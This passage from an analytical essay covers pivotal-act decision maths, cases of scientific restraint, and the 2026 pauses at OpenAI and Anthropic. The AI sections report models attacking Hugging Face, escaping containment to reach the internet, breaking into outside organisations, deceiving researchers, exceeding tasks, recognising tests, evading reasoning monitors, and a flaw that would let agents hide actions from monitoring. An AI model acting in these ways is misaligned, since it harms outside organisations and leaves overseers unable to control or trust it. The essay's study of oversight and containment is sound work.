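which is true while *p* is below about 36%. Above that, the planners do better to go ahead with an act they expect to do more harm than good, because waiting is even worse.

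The test accounts for only part of this. Even without a test, the planners would do better never to act than to act now if *p* were below about 25%.

The limit also depends on how dangerous the rival is.

| Rival's chance of causing harm | Waiting is better while the chance that the rival acts is below |
|---|---|
| 2%, the same as the planners' | 100% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 20% | 9% |
| 100% | 2% |

Much of the dispute over pivotal acts is about the chance that somebody else will act first. Yudkowsky's view belongs near the bottom of the table, since he expects at least one of the groups that catch up with the leader to destroy the world. At those odds, it hardly matters that the act is untested. His critics can therefore accept his estimate of the act's risks and still disagree with him. Critch hopes institutions will stop the dangerous projects, which would lower *p*, and Christiano hopes earlier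 AI systems will make those projects less able to do harm. MIRI's treaty is meant to lower *p* enough that everyone can reasonably wait.

As Critch warned, planners can also raise *p* by preparing to act, because a rival that learns of the plan can do the same calculation about them. If each side thinks the other has a 40% chance of going first and is the careless one, both will act, even though both would rather have waited for the test.

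The calculation also assumes that acting first prevents the rival's act. If it does so only half the time, and the effects of the two acts add up, the limit rises from 36% to about 63%. If it never does, the planners should wait however likely the rival is to act. Ordinary competition between AI companies is like this last case, because training a new model today doesn't prevent competitors from training theirs. A pivotal act is unusual because it is meant to prevent rivals from acting.

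### Three cases in which scientists held back

#### Viruses made more dangerous

Around 2011, research groups in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The US government restricted such gain-of-function research in October 2014, after accidents in its own laboratories that summer. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had possibly exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax and had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers at another federal site had found forgotten vials of smallpox.

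The White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause stopped about twenty projects at first. Virologists complained that some of the work was needed to develop treatments for MERS, and the National Institutes of Health later exempted about half the projects.

The pause lasted until December 2017, but people disagreed about what it covered. In 2016 NIH decided the pause didn't apply to bat coronavirus experiments it funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through the American group EcoHealth Alliance. NIH required the researchers to stop if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH later said EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH also said those viruses were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have been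 its source.

After 2017, a government panel reviewed proposals for the most dangerous experiments, but it received only a handful. A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research and write a stricter policy, so more than ten years after the original pause, the government was still deciding which experiments to restrict.

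#### Mirror bacteria

The molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and every known organism uses the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria recognise their targets largely by shape, so they might be unable to stop a mirror bacterium.

In December 2024, 38 scientists urged in the journal *Science* that nobody create a mirror bacterium without compelling evidence that it would be safe. They acted on their own study of the danger, not in response to an accident. Some had hoped to make mirror cells themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had given up her project.

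The call required giving up little, because researchers could still study individual mirror molecules, which may make long-lasting medicines. Scientists then held conferences in Paris and Manchester, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. Scientists still disagree about where research should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would help manufacture medicines but would also be a large step towards a mirror bacterium.

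The restraint seems to have held so far, but it hasn't yet been seriously tested. In 2024 the scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so nobody has had to abandon one that was nearly finished.

#### A balloon over Sweden

In 2021 a Harvard team planned to test equipment on a balloon flight over northern Sweden, to prepare for a solar geoengineering experiment called SCoPEx. That flight would not have released anything, but on a later one the team hoped to release up to two kilograms of mineral particles and measure how they behaved. The Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people, objected along with Swedish environmental groups. They thought geoengineering was too dangerous to develop, and complained that nobody had consulted them.

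Harvard had appointed an independent committee to advise on the project. The committee recommended consulting people in Sweden before the flight, and the Swedish Space Corporation called the flight off. Harvard ended the project in 2024. This meant losing measurements that could have improved computer models of geoengineering, whether or not the results favoured it.

The cancellation held, but it applied only to Harvard. In 2022 an American start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking the government, which announced a ban the following January. The start-up might well have done this even if SCoPEx had gone ahead, but of the two projects, critics stopped the one that gave them a way to object.

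### The AI companies' pauses of 2026

Scientists could give up work on mirror bacteria with little loss because no customers, investors or large laboratories depended on it. AI companies have all three, and they increasingly use AI to do the research. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on its next model, Astra. This may have been the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

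OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing model development. The company's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and early tests suggested that Astra, which had no part in the attack, might be able to break into well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided job by job which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for what it does) for two weeks on models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

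The table lists the main pauses and their status in December 2026.

| What the company held back | What came before it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack and early tests of Astra | Resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same | Restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | A model in training reached an outside chatbot in September | Resumed on 1 October, without internet access |
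| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on staying within its task | Not released; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests | Paused for several weeks in the summer |
| Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | No incident, according to Anthropic | Delayed from November until at least January |

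#### How OpenAI decided to resume

In August OpenAI said it needed stronger isolation, wider monitoring and more evidence of aligned behaviour from smaller runs before starting its largest run. Staff are now supposed to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts about it is false. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment research into the new, more secure environments first, so the pause caused less delay to work that might make later training safer.

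These measures took a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack cost $4 million to $15 million.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. Just over three weeks later, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and OpenAI paused training again.

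During this pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to look for ways out. After the July attack, it had kept a few outside connections for measurement, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, but decided to keep its most capable models off the internet during training until it has adequate safeguards.

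OpenAI was therefore wrong about its defences in August, and it found out through another escape. The search by AI agents is a test worth waiting for, and it would have been more valuable before the first restart. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was ready. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

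#### The model OpenAI withheld

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) reports, based on a Wall Street Journal article, that during internal testing the model didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying that the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

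OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz reviews the safety report OpenAI published with the new model. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models improve.

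The scores alone can't show that, but good results are less reassuring when a model recognises tests. GPT-6.2 Astra is also OpenAI's first released model to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Withholding GPT-6.1 kept one unreliable model from customers but did not slow the use of AI in AI research for long.

#### Anthropic's delay

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations during badly configured tests. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

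On 30 November Anthropic went further and delayed its next model's pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had raised its standards and wanted time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Dario Amodei as saying he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

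Anthropic also introduced a rule that it must wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. The rule should help if Anthropic can find a model's serious faults within two weeks. It will do little about faults that appear only during long projects, or that a model hides when it recognises a test.

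### What these pauses suggest about AI-driven research

Banning the use of a frontier AI is not enough, because the model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, which made it harder for criminals to use them. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, and no customer had asked them to do anything.

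This also limits a proposal discussed at Anthropic and OpenAI in November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than two dozen people told Axios about a widening gap between what AI can do and how well people can control it. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (Exame, 2026), a Brazilian account of the story, says one option was to keep future frontier models inside the laboratories, and another was to stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had announced such a decision. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company doesn't remove the risks.

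Companies therefore have to restrict what an AI can reach while it is doing research, and how strictly depends on the research. Mathematics is the easiest case. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with the help of a research version of Claude. Exame reports that two communities of mathematicians and programmers who check proofs by computer said they had verified it. Yudkowsky had listed proving this theorem as an example of an achievement that wouldn't be pivotal. People can check the proof without trusting the AI that helped write it, and the proof does nothing by itself, but the model that produced it still needs to be contained.

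Research on security flaws needs tighter limits because each result can be used to attack a system or to repair it. During OpenAI's tests, its agents found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the code in February, before anyone knew that the error was a security problem, but they released the corrected version only after OpenAI told them. If companies had stopped all such research, the flawed version would have stayed in use until somebody else found the problem. It makes more sense to let agents search for flaws in a sealed environment and to report them first to the people who can repair them.

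In biology, designing something should also be kept separate from making it. An AI can safely help compare vaccine designs if people check them and do the laboratory work. It shouldn't be able to order DNA or run a laboratory without supervision. Supervision isn't enough for a few products, such as mirror bacteria or the plastic-eating microbe, and nobody should make them until there is strong evidence that they can't spread out of control.

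AI research that improves AI is the hardest to classify. It resembles the self-spreading case, because a faulty model could pass its faults on to its successors, and a successor could be copied to thousands of machines within hours. But the same research produces better alignment methods and monitoring, so parties that agreed to halt all of it would have to accept losing work that might reduce the danger.

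Short of a halt, people can require a review between model generations. According to Mathur, the law Amodei proposed in his follow-up essay would require companies to assess the risks before they trained a new frontier model or used it internally, and would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Regulators could block training as well as release, and the rules would limit how far AI can be used to improve AI. Reviewing models this early fits the evidence from OpenAI better than reviewing them at release, because both of its escapes happened during training or testing.

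The reviewers would need authority to say no. In August and October, OpenAI set the conditions for resuming, decided whether it had met them, and was also the one set back by waiting. The people who paused gain-of-function funding were at least separate from the laboratories that wanted to do the experiments.

### The case against restriction

#### Lost cures

Like opponents of a halt, people who want fewer restrictions object that if a cure is delayed, people will die, and nobody will know who they were. Regulators more readily notice harm from things they approve than harm from things they delay, so they may be too cautious.

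This is a good argument for most medical research. In the earlier example, waiting for the test is better than acting at once only if the possible harm is more than about 5.4 times the benefit. The harm from a new painkiller that might make some patients ill could easily fall below that threshold, particularly if doctors can stop prescribing it. The harm from the microbe would be far above the threshold, because nobody could recall the microbe. With a harm of 100, the delay could remove nearly 80% of the benefit and the planners would still do better to wait for the test than to abandon the idea.

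A narrow restriction may also prevent very little useful research. The call not to make mirror bacteria did not extend to mirror medicines, and an AI can propose a drug without live internet access. A cure is much more likely to depend on using AI in biology at all than on letting an AI run a laboratory unsupervised.

#### Displacement to less careful groups

A restriction might simply move the research to people who take fewer precautions. Anthropic made a similar argument in February 2026, when it withdrew its promise to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. It said the world might become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections.

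The balloons in Mexico show that the danger is real. It is greatest where the research is cheap, many people can do it and nobody can see them. It is smaller for frontier training, which still takes many chips, but even there, a restriction that binds only the careful companies will reduce their lead over the others.

How much companies lose by pausing depends on how long they pause. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, so if all the American companies paused for six weeks, they would lose about an eighth to a quarter of their lead. OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost its position by pausing, since it claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work. But its pauses lasted only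 weeks, so they are weak evidence of how much a company would lose by stopping for a year.

The argument from displacement is also weaker when careful companies publish their methods, because a less careful rival can then catch up partly by copying them. A company that continues its research to stay ahead may therefore be helping its rivals keep up. This objection doesn't apply if the rival is working independently.

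#### Rules that outlive their reasons

Restrictions can last long after people learn that a danger was smaller than they feared. In 1970 the United States put LSD and psilocybin in its most tightly controlled class of drugs. Research on patients almost stopped for decades, although some early studies had suggested the drugs might help with depression or addiction. Officials had little to gain by reopening the question, and without research there was little new evidence to persuade them.

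Restrictions on AI-driven research could outlast their usefulness too. A rule that names a model size or a type of training will be out of date within a few years, and companies that already meet it may defend it because it keeps out competitors. An AI safety agency would also have a reason to keep finding work for itself.

The rules on recombinant DNA are a more encouraging precedent. They were strict when they began in 1976, but American officials started to relax them within a few years as experiments done under the rules showed less danger than scientists had feared. Stopping a whole field would also stop the research that could justify easing the restrictions, so a ban should leave room for safe experiments that test the danger.

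An expiry date also helps, because supporters of a restriction must then make the case for it again. Expiry dates suit limits on internet access or on unsupervised laboratory work, where officials can restore a rule if they drop it too early. A ban on making mirror bacteria should not expire automatically, since somebody could make them during a lapse of even a few months. People who want to lift that ban should first have to show that the bacteria would be safe.
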